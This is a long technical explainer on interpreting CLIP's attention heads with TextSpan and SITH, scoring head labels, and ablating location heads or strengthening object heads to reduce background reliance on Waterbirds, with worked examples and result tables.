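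Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, built this search into CLIP-InterpreT, a tool that works with six CLIP models. Since several heads can share a property, the tool can combine all the heads with the same label before comparing images. With the colour heads of a ViT-B/32, a photo of a tiger retrieved images with the same orange, black and green. In another model, a single photo of pandas retrieved images with similar colours through one head and images of other animals through another. A "style" head matched the Taj Mahal with buildings of similar architecture. The paper gives no retrieval scores for these examples, so they show that the method can work but not how often.

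### How the text pool and the namer shape the labels

TextSpan can only select from the texts it is given. If "red" were missing from the pool in the worked example, TextSpan would select "warm colours" in the first round, and the head would get a vaguer label even though the head itself had not changed.

Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a pool of short, general descriptions that each name one characteristic, such as "Warm indoor scene". After a first run, they asked for more descriptions of the kinds that had turned up, including colours and letters. This probably makes the labels for colour and letter heads more precise, but it also favours those properties over ones that nobody noticed in the first run. For example, a head that responds to camera lenses or image compression would have few matching descriptions.

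They compared the pool of ChatGPT descriptions with 3,498 common English words and with 3,498 random vectors. For each pool, they replaced each head's output with its projection onto the chosen texts, mean-ablated the MLPs and the earlier attention layers, and measured accuracy on ImageNet. The ChatGPT descriptions gave the highest accuracy of the three for every number of texts from 10 to 60 per head. A fourth pool contained 28,767 descriptions written for the individual ImageNet classes. It needed fewer texts per head to reach a given accuracy, but with 60 texts it was only slightly more accurate than the ChatGPT descriptions.

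Sixty texts reproduce a head's output well but are too many to read as a description, so in practice people look at the first five. The label is then based on a small part of TextSpan's output, and a head whose first five texts are about colour can have fifty more about other things.

TextSpan also gives each head a list of texts rather than a name, so a person or a language model has to decide what the texts have in common. Gandelsman and colleagues labelled the heads by hand for their experiments on removing the background. The algorithm can choose texts that make no sense. Its first choice for L20.H3 was "Intrica wood carvingte", a garbled entry in the pool whose vector happened to fit. The paper's main table gives five texts about textures for L23.H12, but its full list gives the same five for L22.H0, so it is safer to run TextSpan again before editing the texture head.

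### Why explained variance does not prove a single role

With 60 texts per head, the reconstructed image vectors reached 72.77% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. Averaging the MLPs alone lowers accuracy by 1.13 points, so the texts probably account for little more than a point of the loss. Each head might therefore do what its texts describe.

This result is less impressive than it sounds. Each head in ViT-L/14 passes its information through a bottleneck of 1,024/16 = 64 numbers, so its outputs vary in only about 64 directions. Once TextSpan has projected the candidates into that space, almost any 60 independent texts will cover most of it, whatever they mean. The comparison between pools is better evidence that meaning matters, particularly with few texts per head.

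A few texts can explain all of a head's variance even when the head has more than one role. For example, another invented head has outputs (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). "Red" explains half of its variance and "outdoors" explains the other half, so the head responds equally to colour and place. Removing it as a "location head" would also remove the colour information.

Variance also depends on the images used, so TextSpan would label a head that distinguishes X-rays from ultrasound scans by whatever minor variation it showed on ImageNet. A direction that explains little variance can also be the one that matters for a task. In the first example, "outdoors" explains only 10% of the variance, but a classifier that separates forests from living rooms would depend on it.

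In *Head Pursuit*, a study of heads in language models, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) used a measure that comes closer to capturing a head's role. They ran a similar greedy search, but with a pool that contained only words for one concept, such as the names of countries. A head's score for the concept is the share of its variance that these words explain. They then reversed the sign of the output of the highest-scoring heads in Mistral-7B. With eight heads reversed, 0.8% of the total, the model got noticeably worse at questions whose answer is a country, while its other answers declined more slowly. Reversing random heads had no significant effect. For CLIP, such a measure could give a head separate scores for colour and place instead of a single name.

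### Scoring the labels

Reading every list by eye is slow and hard to reproduce, with 64 heads in one model and dozens more in others. In 2024, Madasu and colleagues therefore applied TextSpan to six CLIP models and had ChatGPT name the heads, using five hand-labelled heads as examples. Their entanglement score measures how often heads share a label. Their association score is the proportion of heads for which a person judged that at least three texts fit the label.

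A year later, *Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) introduced a stricter measure for the same six models. Three language models judge whether each of a head's five texts fits the head's label, and a text counts only if all three agree that it does. The head's Concept Consistency Score is the number of texts that count, from 0 to 5. The table compares the results, and its column for at least three texts adds up the published shares for scores of 3, 4 and 5.

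| Model and training data | Entanglement, 2024 | At least 3 texts fit, 2024 | At least 3 of 5 fit, 2025 | All 5 fit, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 0.44 | 44% | 75% | 17% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 0.52 | 15% | 63% | 23% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 0.50 | 35% | 79% | 21% |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 0.54 | 17% | 77% | 27% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 0.36 | 45% | 66% | 25% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 0.34 | 56% | 84% | 33% |

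The ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B scores best on every measure, and it is the model in which Gandelsman and colleagues identified the roles of heads. Results from it may therefore give too favourable a picture of CLIP in general. Even in this model, all five texts fit one label for only a third of the late heads.

In 2024, Madasu and colleagues concluded that larger models are easier to interpret. Both large models have lower entanglement than all the small ones. (The paper's text says that OpenAI's large model is more entangled than its small ones, but the paper's table shows the opposite.) For the OpenAI models, however, the association score hardly changes with size, at 45% for ViT-L/14 and 44% for ViT-B/32. Low entanglement also doesn't necessarily make a model easier to interpret, because entanglement falls whenever ChatGPT gives similar heads different labels, such as "Locations" and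 "Settings".

The results in the two middle columns differ widely, although the models are the same and the criterion is nearly the same. For the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B, the share rises from 17% to 77%. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 drops from second place to fifth. The networks didn't change between the studies, so the difference must come from the texts, the labels or the judges. Vague labels probably explain part of it. Of the 13 heads in the LAION ViT-B/16 with a perfect score in 2025, four are labeled "Descriptions" or "Descriptive". These labels fit any description of an image, so a head can get a perfect score without having a particular role.

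To check the language models' judgements, one author rated 100 texts, either in total or from each of three models (the wording is ambiguous), and agreed well with them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.81 and 0.83. This supports the judgement that a text fits its label, but it doesn't test whether the label is informative. ChatGPT gave the label "Professions" to a head whose texts included pizzerias, a motorsport race, street fashion, an animal trainer and a leg, and the label's low score showed that it was a poor one.

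Switching heads off is a more direct test of a label. In the 2025 study, Madasu and colleagues set the attention weights of chosen heads to zero while the network ran. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, switching off the ten heads with perfect scores lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 68.2% to 51.7%. Switching off the low-scoring heads lowered it only to 65.4%, but there are only about four of them. Switching off ten random heads, which is a fairer comparison, also lowered accuracy much less. The gap was smaller in the larger models.

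The most convincing result comes from Country-211, where the task is to guess the country in which a photo was taken. Switching off the location heads of a ViT-B/16 lowered accuracy from 22.8% to 14.1%, while switching off heads for unrelated concepts such as animals had little effect. Because the labels helped predict which heads mattered for the task, they give some information about the network as well as about the list of texts. The list of perfect-scoring heads for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 has just one labelled "Locations", L11.H6, and two labelled "Settings", so the model may depend on very few heads for much of its geographic information.

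Heads with clear roles can still contribute to social bias. Madasu and colleagues measured how much the models' associations between portraits and 104 occupations varied by race or gender. Switching off the perfect-scoring heads reduced this variation in eleven of twelve comparisons, but some of the reductions were tiny, and switching off these heads also lowers accuracy on ordinary tasks.

Other measures of specialisation need no text. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) describes DINOv2-type models that learn to spread their heads over different parts of the image. It measures the entropy of the attention weights, which is low when a head concentrates on a few patches. Individual heads had lower entropy than in the original DINOv2, but the average of all heads' weights had high entropy, so the heads concentrated on different regions. *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid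 ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) uses an index of how strongly heads in language models' image encoders separate foreground from background, in either direction. It reports a correlation across architectures but does not claim that more specialised heads help on every task. These measures show where a head attends, but not what information it copies from there.

### SITH: reading a head's weights instead of its outputs

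TextSpan gives one list for the whole head and needs images to produce it. SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), which Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *From Weights to Concepts*, instead analyses the matrix W that determines what information a head copies. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, rewrites the effect of this matrix on a token z as a sum:

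W·z = Σᵢ σᵢ (uᵢ·z) vᵢ.

For each term, the head computes how much of the direction uᵢ the token contains, multiplies the result by a fixed strength σᵢ, and outputs that amount of the direction vᵢ. A head in ViT-L/14 has 64 such terms, which makes 4,096 for the last four layers.

To describe a rule, Gentile and colleagues project its writing direction vᵢ into the joint space and approximate it as a weighted sum of a few concepts, with no negative weights. Simply taking the nearest concepts gives repetitive lists. A direction that stands for a red apple, for instance, might come out as "apple" alone. The usual greedy method starts with the nearest concept and keeps adding whichever one best matches what is still unexplained, but the result can be a jumble. Their algorithm, COMP (Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit), also considers how well a candidate γ fits the concepts it has already chosen:

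score(γ) = r·γ + λ × (average similarity of γ to the chosen concepts),

where r is the unexplained remainder and λ sets how much coherence counts. With λ = 0 this is the usual method. Gentile and colleagues mostly use λ = 0.3 and five concepts per direction.

The results largely agree with TextSpan and add detail. The strongest rule of L22.H7, the season head, writes "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". TextSpan had found pairs, trios and groups of people for L20.H4, but the head's strongest rule writes "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", so the number two seems to matter more than the people. In L23.H8, a colour head, separate rules write red, purple, blue and orange. These rules also read colours, but usually not the ones they write. For example, one reads orange and writes purple, and another reads yellow and writes blue. It is therefore easier to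 establish a head's general theme than what any one rule does.

SITH also clarifies head L23.H11, which TextSpan only partly explained. TextSpan's first texts for this head were the letters N and J, followed by "Serendipitous discovery", "A fin" and "Unusual angle". In SITH's analysis, the head's strongest rules are all about letters, so TextSpan may have chosen the last three texts for their spelling. Similarly, in a letter head of the larger ViT-H/14, the concepts for one direction are "baby dog", "d'you", "fdi", "fpd" and "fddi". Gentile and colleagues reasonably name this direction "the letter D", though "baby dog" alone could suggest that it represents animals.

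Gentile and colleagues compared TextSpan's pool of 3,498 texts with pools of 15,000, 153,000 and 1.35 million concepts. The largest, taken from the multilingual knowledge base ConceptNet, reconstructed the heads' writing directions most accurately with every method they tried. It also includes sexual and violent terms that curated pools leave out, which are needed to find the directions that encode such content. Even with 50 concepts per direction, no method reconstructed every direction perfectly, and the fit was worse in layers 20 to 22 than in the last layer. Still, replacing the last layer's writing directions with their reconstructions barely changed zero-shot accuracy on several datasets.

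To test the descriptions, Gentile and colleagues retrieved the images most similar to each direction from CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned images, and had a language model with vision rate how well they matched. SITH scored higher than TextSpan in all four layers, even when TextSpan also used ConceptNet. Part of this advantage probably comes from the test itself, since a description of one direction should match that direction's images better than a description of a whole head does. The coherence ratings also need caution, because COMP tends to select concepts that resemble each other. A coherent list is therefore partly a product of the algorithm and only weak evidence that the direction has a single meaning.

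The sign of vᵢ is also arbitrary, because reversing both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves the rule unchanged. A head writes along vᵢ for some tokens and in the opposite direction for others. Since COMP allows only positive weights, its five concepts describe one end of this axis but little of the other.

The method, which Gentile and colleagues call data-free, reads the rules from the weights alone. To compare the rules with texts, however, it subtracts an average image vector computed from CC12M, because image and text vectors occupy different regions of the joint space. The more important difference from TextSpan is that this method describes what a head is able to write, whereas TextSpan measures what the head actually wrote on a particular set of images. How often a head writes what its weights allow depends on the images and on where the head attends. For waterbirds, a rule about ponds matters only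 if ponds trigger it, which can be checked by examining the head's outputs on photographs of ponds.

The same themes recur in other models. Gentile and colleagues found colour heads in ViT-B/32 (L11.H2) and ViT-H/14 (L31.H13), and a location head in MobileCLIP (L22.H10), which has a different architecture and training procedure. The heads' positions differ, though, even between models of the same size. L22.H13 responds to geography in the LAION version of ViT-L/14, but Madasu and colleagues list it under "Animals" in OpenAI's version. Anyone who edits a different model therefore has to label its heads again.

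## Removing CLIP's location heads to reduce reliance on the background

CLIP's errors on Waterbirds follow the background, and TextSpan finds heads in late layers that respond to places. In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues removed these location heads' contributions from the image vector and classified the birds again without further training. Worst-group accuracy rose in all three models they tested, by 25 points in one and 6 in another, though removing random heads also helped in two of the three.

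### The procedure

1. Measure accuracy separately for every combination of class and cue, to confirm that the errors follow the cue.
2. Read the TextSpan lists and pick the heads whose texts describe the cue.
3. Replace each chosen head's direct contribution with its average over a set of images (mean-ablation).
4. Measure accuracy in every group again.
5. Repeat the removal with randomly chosen heads, to see how much of the change depends on the labels.

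For a set S of chosen heads, step 3 turns the image vector v into

v′ = v − Σ (c_head − average c_head), summed over the heads in S.

Removing heads this way changes only their direct contributions, so the network does not have to run again. One can store every head's contribution once, then test removing different sets of heads by subtraction.

In an invented example, CLIP classifies a photo of a landbird on water. The margin is the image's similarity to "landbird" minus its similarity to "waterbird", so the classifier answers "landbird" when the margin is positive. An object head contributes +0.04 to the margin, a location head contributes −0.06, and everything else contributes +0.01. The total is −0.01, so the classifier wrongly answers "waterbird". If the location head's average contribution is 0, replacing its output with its average raises the margin to +0.05, and the classifier correctly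 answers "landbird". The table adds four more images.

| Image | Object head | Location head | Rest | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on water | +0.04 | −0.06 | +0.01 | −0.01 (wrong) | +0.05 |
| Landbird on land | +0.04 | +0.06 | +0.01 | +0.11 | +0.05 |
| Waterbird on land | −0.04 | +0.06 | +0.01 | +0.03 (wrong) | −0.03 |
| Waterbird on water | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.01 | −0.09 | −0.03 |
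| Blurred waterbird on water | 0.00 | −0.06 | +0.01 | −0.05 | +0.01 (wrong) |

After the removal, the background no longer affects the margin, and the classifier gets both mismatched birds right. However, it can no longer identify the blurred waterbird, because the object head provides too little information and the earlier correct answer depended on the water. Removing a cue lowers accuracy on images where the cue was the only usable evidence, so step 4 covers every group, not only the worst one.

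### Results on Waterbirds

Gandelsman and colleagues used the late heads' TextSpan lists to label the heads by hand, then mean-ablated every head labelled as geographic location or type of place. The table gives their results in percent.

| Model | Worst group, intact | Worst group, best of five random removals | Worst group, location heads removed | Average, intact | Average, location heads removed |
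|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 | 76.7 | 83.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 | 73.1 | 84.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 | 77.0 | 84.1 |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 25.2 points for ViT-L/14, 11.9 for ViT-B/16 and 6.1 for ViT-H/14. ViT-H/14, the largest model, had the lowest worst-group accuracy both before and after the edit, and it remained below the 50% expected from random guessing. The paper's introduction mentions only ViT-L/14's improvement from 48% to 73%, by far the largest of the three.

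Average accuracy, unweighted over the balanced test set, rose by 7 to 11 points. In ordinary photographs the background usually matches the subject, so relying on it causes fewer errors for the edit to correct.

### Comparison with random removals

As a control, Gandelsman and colleagues removed ten random heads in each of five trials and reported the best result. For ViT-L/14, the best random removal gained ten points, or 40% of the gain from removing the labelled heads. For ViT-B/16, it gained 6.7 points, or 56%. For ViT-H/14, none of the five random removals helped. Removing the labelled heads therefore gained 15.2 points more than the best random removal for ViT-L/14, 5.2 more for ViT-B/16 and 6.3 more for ViT-H/14.

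The control is the best of five random removals, chosen by test score, so it is harder to beat than a typical random removal. The average and spread over many draws would have been more useful, since five are too few to estimate well how often a random removal helps.

Some of the random draws may have contained location heads. In the published lists for ViT-L/14, at least eight of the 64 late heads have five texts that all describe a place or a type of scene. L20.H6, for example, has a city square, a village alleyway, a cathedral, the Alaskan wilderness and an airport terminal. If the ten random heads came from the last four layers, about three draws in four would include at least one of these eight. The paper doesn't report which layers the random heads came from. It also doesn't report how many location heads were removed using the labels, so it is unclear whether ten random heads is a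 comparable number.

Removing heads can also raise worst-group accuracy by making the classifier favour one class. In ViT-L/14 the worst group was landbirds on water, and a small increase in every image's "landbird" score would raise accuracy for that group. In the invented example, adding 0.02 to every margin corrects the landbird on water without changing the location head, but it moves the margin of the waterbird on land further in the wrong direction.

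In 2025, Madasu and colleagues found a similar effect on a different task when they switched heads off. On Oxford-Pets, a set of cat and dog photographs, the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B scored 54.1% with all its heads, 56.1% without the heads whose texts fitted their labels best, and 57.2% without the heads whose texts fitted worst. An improvement after removing heads is therefore weak evidence that those heads had the role on their label. A better control for Waterbirds would remove the same number of heads from the same layers, but none of the known location heads, and report results for all four groups.

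### Results for each group

Comparing accuracy across the four groups helps distinguish a real reduction in background reliance from a shift towards predicting one class. Such a shift raises accuracy on one class and lowers it on the other. Reducing reliance on the background raises accuracy in both groups where bird and background don't match, and may lower it where they do. The table gives accuracy before and after removing the location heads.

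| Group | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |
| Landbird on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
| Waterbird on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |

The ViT-L/14 results are close to the ideal pattern. Both mismatched groups improved, by 25.2 and 11.6 points, and the only loss was one point on waterbirds over water, which a tilt can't explain. The random control has only a worst-group figure, so its ten-point gain could still come from a tilt.

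The edited model still relies on the background. ViT-L/14's accuracy on landbirds was 47.1 points higher on land than on water before the removal, and 22.0 points higher afterwards. For waterbirds, the gap fell from 26.9 to 14.3 points. Heads without a location label may still carry information about the background, especially in layer 20, where many lists mix places with other things. The edit also leaves the background's indirect effects in place.

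ViT-B/16 improved in both mismatched groups and got worse in both matched ones, as one would expect if it had been using the background as real evidence. Its accuracy on waterbirds on water fell by 5.6 points. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common each group is. In the Waterbirds training set, matched photographs outnumber mismatched ones by about 95 to 5. With a similar split of 76% landbirds on land, 19% waterbirds on water, 4% landbirds on water and 1% waterbirds on land, ViT-B/16's average accuracy would fall from 91.9% to 90.1%, although its worst group gains almost 12 points. ViT-L/14's average would rise slightly, from 92.3% to 93.3%.

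The worst group of ViT-H/14 is waterbirds on land, not landbirds on water. Accuracy on waterbirds rose 6.1 points on land but fell 7.5 on water, so the removal seems partly to have shifted accuracy from one background to the other. Averaged over the two backgrounds, it was 53.5% before the removal and 52.8% after. The model's main problem is that it answers "landbird" too often, which removing location heads doesn't fix. Rewording the two class descriptions or shifting the threshold might help more. The model's overall average still rose by seven points, because both landbird groups improved and more than three-quarters of the test images show landbirds. Each waterbird group has only about 640 images, so the model's 43.3% accuracy on waterbirds on land has a standard error of about two points, and the 6.1-point gain is less certain than the gains of the other two models.

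### Mean-ablation or zeroing

Gandelsman and colleagues describe step 3 in two ways. In the paper's main text, they say they mean-ablated the location heads, but in the caption of an appendix table on average accuracy, they say they zeroed the heads' direct effects. On their project page, they say only that they "ablated" the heads. Anyone who repeats the experiment should check the code and record which operation it performs.

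The two operations remove the same variation between images. Zeroing subtracts the head's whole contribution, while mean-ablation subtracts it and then adds the average back. The average is the same vector for every image, so the two margins differ by a constant:

margin with mean-ablation = margin with zeroing + (average c_head) · (t_land − t_water),

where t_land and t_water are the text vectors of the two classes, scaled to length one. If the average favours neither class, the constant is zero and the choice doesn't matter. Otherwise the choice shifts every image towards the same class, and this is exactly the kind of tilt that can raise or lower worst-group accuracy.

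For the same reason, it matters which images are used to compute the average. In the invented example, the location head averages 0 because half of the images show land and half show water. If most showed water, the average might be −0.04. The landbird on water would then end up at +0.01 instead of +0.05, barely enough to be classified correctly, while the blurred waterbird would end up at −0.03 and still be classified correctly. For the earlier ablations of whole layers, Gandelsman and colleagues averaged over ImageNet's validation images. They don't specify which images they used for Waterbirds.

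Research on language models suggests that the choice between zeroing activations and replacing them with their average matters more when that average is far from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two operations on the one percent of a model's units most involved in a grammatical pattern. In five model families whose units have average activations very close to zero, the accuracy losses from the two operations correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, whose averages often differ clearly from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. CLIP's image vectors occupy a region of the joint space away from its text vectors, so their average isn't zero, and the averages of single heads probably aren't either. It would therefore be safest to report results for both operations.

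### Picking the heads by hand

For ViT-L/14, some heads are easy to classify. The texts for L21.H1 name the southeastern United States, the Netherlands, Brazil, the Australian bushlands and the English countryside. Others are borderline:

- L21.H13 has a farmhouse, a fishing port, Liechtenstein and the Florida Everglades, but also a motorsport race.
- L23.H5 has tree branches, "Flowing water bodies", a meadow, a plume of smoke and spring blossoms.
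- L22.H4 has "Serene waterfront scene" among dogs, toddlers, a baby and sports.
- L21.H15 has "Submerged underwater scene" and "Wildlife in their natural habitat", but also scribbles and surrealist art.

L23.H5 seems to match the contrast between water and forest in Waterbirds better than a head that distinguishes Arizona from Cyprus does, but someone looking for "locations" could easily miss it. Madasu and colleagues, for instance, list it under "Nature". Gandelsman and colleagues don't list the heads they removed or report separate results for the geographic heads and the scene heads, so we can't tell which of the two groups produced the gain.

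Labels also vary with the model and the labeller. In OpenAI's ViT-L/14, ChatGPT gave 16 heads labels that fitted all five of each head's texts, and nine of those labels were "Locations". Removing all nine heads would be a far larger intervention than removing the only "Locations" head on the corresponding list for OpenAI's ViT-B/16. The 2025 paper *Debiasing CLIP* replaces manual selection of the heads with an automatic search.

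Some heads respond to both the cue and the class, and no label can separate the two. We can measure how much a head responds to each by comparing its contributions across the four Waterbirds groups. Suppose a head's average contributions to the margin are as follows (these values are also invented).

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | +0.07 | −0.03 |
| Waterbird | +0.03 | −0.07 |

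Moving a bird from water to land changes the head's contribution by 0.10, and replacing a waterbird with a landbird on the same background changes it by 0.04. Removing the head therefore removes a large background effect and a smaller amount of real information about the bird. A head like this could explain the losses on waterbirds over water in ViT-B/16 and ViT-H/14, but so could the loss of a helpful background, as with the blurred waterbird. Testing the edited model on birds against a plain grey background would help distinguish the two explanations, because the second predicts little or no loss there.

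The procedure also requires someone to know the misleading cue in advance. This is easy on Waterbirds, because Sagawa and colleagues built the dataset around it. *SegDebias* (2025) criticises many methods that correct a model at test time for relying on such prior knowledge of a dataset's bias. It proposes outlining the object with a segmentation model, then adjusting the background until it is equally similar to every class description. The user doesn't have to name the cue, but the method assumes that the cue lies outside the object, so it would not remove a misleading colour on the bird itself.

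### Heatmaps can miss the background

*Concept Regions Matter* (CVPR 2026) found that heatmaps from the head decomposition can be misleading when used to check whether the background caused a photograph to be misclassified. The paper introduces a competing method, CCI, which divides an image into seven clusters of patches and masks them in the last transformer block to estimate each cluster's importance.

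The *Concept Regions Matter* supplement compares the two methods on Waterbirds images that CLIP misclassified, using bird outlines from an automatic segmentation tool. The average attention on the background was 0.1639 for CCI and 0.0423 for the decomposition heatmaps, which mostly highlighted the bird. Someone who relied on the decomposition heatmaps might conclude that CLIP focused on the bird but still misclassified it, and would have no reason to remove the location heads.

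This probably happens because tokens have exchanged information in earlier layers. A late head may copy information about the lake from a token on the bird's wing, so the heatmap highlights the wing. This also explains how removing location heads can help when a heatmap barely highlights the background.

The comparison is limited because the researchers were testing their own method, and they treat a higher background score as more accurate without showing for each image that the background caused the error. This assumption is reasonable for many of the images, because the dataset was built to provoke such errors, but not for all of them. The figures are also averages, and the supplement doesn't relate them to the effect of removing any heads.

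Changing the background and checking whether CLIP's prediction changes tests its reliance on the background more directly than either heatmap does. *Concept Regions Matter* used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in front of 20 backgrounds, which gave 33,000 images, and then averaged CLIP's predictions for each background over all the objects. Railway tracks produced "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car", deserts produced "Arabian camel", and rocky shores produced "water ouzel" and "hermit crab". A table of these averages can reveal a cue that nobody had suspected, so making one could be the first step of the procedure when the dataset has no known bias.

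The sensitive classes were mostly the same across CLIP models. But when the background changed, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 lost about 80% of its accuracy on barn spiders, while ViT-B/16 lost about 20%. So the first step, like labelling the heads, has to be repeated for each model.

### Side effects on other tasks and on social bias

A head that carries a misleading cue for one task may be useful for another. When Madasu and colleagues switched off the heads with perfectly fitting labels in the LAION ViT-L/14, accuracy fell from 26.4% to 16.4% on Country-211, a country-guessing task, and from 91.0% to 86.5% on Food-101, a set of food photographs. These figures don't measure the side effects of the Waterbirds edit, because they come from switching off heads of every kind, not just the location heads, inside the running network. Gandelsman and colleagues give no results for their edited models on other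 tasks. Since their edit changes only the final vector, a search system could keep the original vector and use the edited one only for classifying birds.

The conflict between accuracy and unwanted associations may be harder to avoid for social bias. In their portrait test, Madasu and colleagues measured MaxSkew, which is high when one race or gender is strongly overrepresented among the portraits that best match an occupation. The table shows three of the models before and after they switched off the heads whose labels fit perfectly.

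| Model | Race skew | Gender skew | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 64.61 → 55.55 | 40.19 → 38.21 | 68.2 → 51.7 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 59.28 → 59.75 | 34.70 → 32.23 | 78.3 → 75.7 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 61.92 → 55.59 | 43.02 → 39.17 | 83.4 → 80.1 |

Race skew fell most in OpenAI's ViT-B/16, but that model's accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are hard for classifiers, also fell by almost half, from 49.9% to 25.5%. The trade-off was better in the LAION ViT-L/14, where race skew fell by 6.3 points and CIFAR-100 accuracy by 3.3. In OpenAI's ViT-L/14, race skew rose slightly.

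Madasu and colleagues call this a paradox because the heads that contribute most to accuracy are also, in their view, the main source of bias. The claim about accuracy has better support, because they also tried removing equally many random heads, and accuracy fell much less. For bias, they report only the intact model and the model without the high-scoring heads. A model that matched portraits to occupations at random would show very little skew, so some of the reduction may simply reflect a loss of information about the portraits. To test whether the high-scoring heads contribute more to bias than other heads do, one could remove random heads until accuracy fell by the same amount, then measure the skew.

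## Choosing what to remove without labelling heads by hand

Two people reading the same TextSpan lists can pick different location heads, and the lists don't show which heads cause CLIP's errors. In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues therefore search for the heads automatically. Their method, Locate-Then-Correct, compares images that CLIP gets wrong with similar images that it gets right. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy by 21 to 30 points in three CLIP models. Most of the gain came from strengthening heads that recognise birds rather than removing heads that respond to the background. These figures are from the 2025 preprint; ICML published the work in 2026 as *Locate then Correct*, with the same claims in the abstract.

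### How the search works

In a photo of a waterbird on water, bird and background push CLIP towards the same answer, so their effects are hard to separate. When they don't match, they compete. If CLIP gets a landbird on water wrong, the background has probably outweighed the bird, and if it gets the image right, the bird has probably outweighed the background. The search therefore uses only mismatched images:

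1. Split the mismatched images into those that CLIP classifies wrongly and those it classifies correctly.
2. For each image, compute how far each head favours the predicted class over the other one: score = c_head · (t_predicted − t_other), where t stands for a class's text vector.
3. Give the head with the highest score a 1 and every other head a 0. Averaging over the images gives the share of images in which each head came top.
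4. Subtract each head's share among the correct images from its share among the wrong ones. Remove the heads with a large positive difference and strengthen those with a large negative one.

"Large" means more than 1/K, where K is the number of heads that ranked first at least once. In an invented example with ten wrong and ten correct images, K is 3, so the threshold is about 0.33.

| Head | Came top, wrong images | Came top, correct images | Difference | Action |
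|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | +0.6 | Remove |
| B | 1 | 7 | −0.6 | Strengthen |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | Leave alone |

The paper defines the score in step 2 inconsistently, first with the predicted class and later with the true class. Only the predicted class seems to fit step 3. In a misclassified image, the head that most favours the true class is the one least influenced by the background, so removing it would make classification worse.

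Step 3 keeps the list of heads short, but it gives a share of zero to any head that comes second in every image, however much that head contributes. The search can therefore find the strongest background head and miss the others. In ViT-L/14, it selected only one head for removal.

### Strengthening the heads that recognise birds

Yeo and colleagues remove the selected heads by mean-ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over the dataset. They report that zeroing these heads instead made no difference.

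To strengthen a head, they first ask GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, for visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds. Each difference is a pair of short descriptions, one per class. They encode both descriptions with CLIP, subtract one vector from the other, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction u. They then replace the head's output c with

c + (c · u) u,

which doubles the part of the output that lies along u and leaves the rest unchanged. They repeat this for every pair of descriptions.

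The invented birds from the previous section show how this differs from removal. CLIP misclassified the landbird on water because the object head contributed +0.04 to the margin, the location head −0.06, and everything else +0.01. If u points along the difference between the two classes, doubling the object head's contribution raises the margin from −0.01 to +0.03, so the classifier correctly answers "landbird". The waterbird on land moves from +0.03 to −0.01, which is also correct. The blurred waterbird on water stays at −0.05 and remains correct because the classifier can still use the background, whereas removing the location head had made the classifier get it wrong.

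Applying the doubling to single heads matters because doubling the whole image vector along the same u would double the margin without changing its sign, so every wrong answer would stay wrong. When Yeo and colleagues applied the descriptions to the whole vector, worst-group accuracy was 45.6% for ViT-B/16, 45.2% for ViT-L/14 and 42.8% for ViT-H/14, close to or below plain CLIP.

A language model may also name the misleading cue as a difference between the classes. The paper's example is the pair "water background" and "land background". Applying such a pair only to heads that respond mainly to birds probably limits the damage, but the choice of descriptions still affects the result. Across three sets of descriptions, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy was 0.5 points for ViT-B/16, 2.9 for ViT-L/14 and 5.5 for ViT-H/14.

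### Which labels the method needs

The search needs labels for each image's true class, to tell right answers from wrong ones, and its background, to find the mismatched images. Yeo and colleagues used 4,795 labelled images, 240 of them mismatched, which is the size of the Waterbirds training set. They report that a fifth of the labels can be enough to find the best heads, and that fewer than 50 images sufficed for some model sizes.

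CLIP can also supply the background labels, by classifying each image zero-shot as land or water. With these predicted labels, worst-group accuracy was 75.5% for ViT-L/14 and 73.7% for ViT-H/14, slightly higher than with the true labels. For ViT-B/16, it fell from 73.3% with the true labels to 61.8%. Someone still has to suspect that the background is a source of spurious correlation and provide the names of the birds.

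Restricting the search to mismatched images was essential for ViT-B/16. When Yeo and colleagues searched the full dataset, the method misidentified a head that carries the background as one that recognises birds and strengthened it, and worst-group accuracy fell to 15%. ViT-H/14 lost only two points, and in ViT-L/14 the search found the same heads with the full dataset as with mismatched images alone.

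### Results on Waterbirds

Yeo and colleagues compared their method with removing heads labelled by hand and with two methods that edit whole vectors by projection. Projecting out a direction means subtracting a vector's component along it, as TextSpan does after choosing each text.

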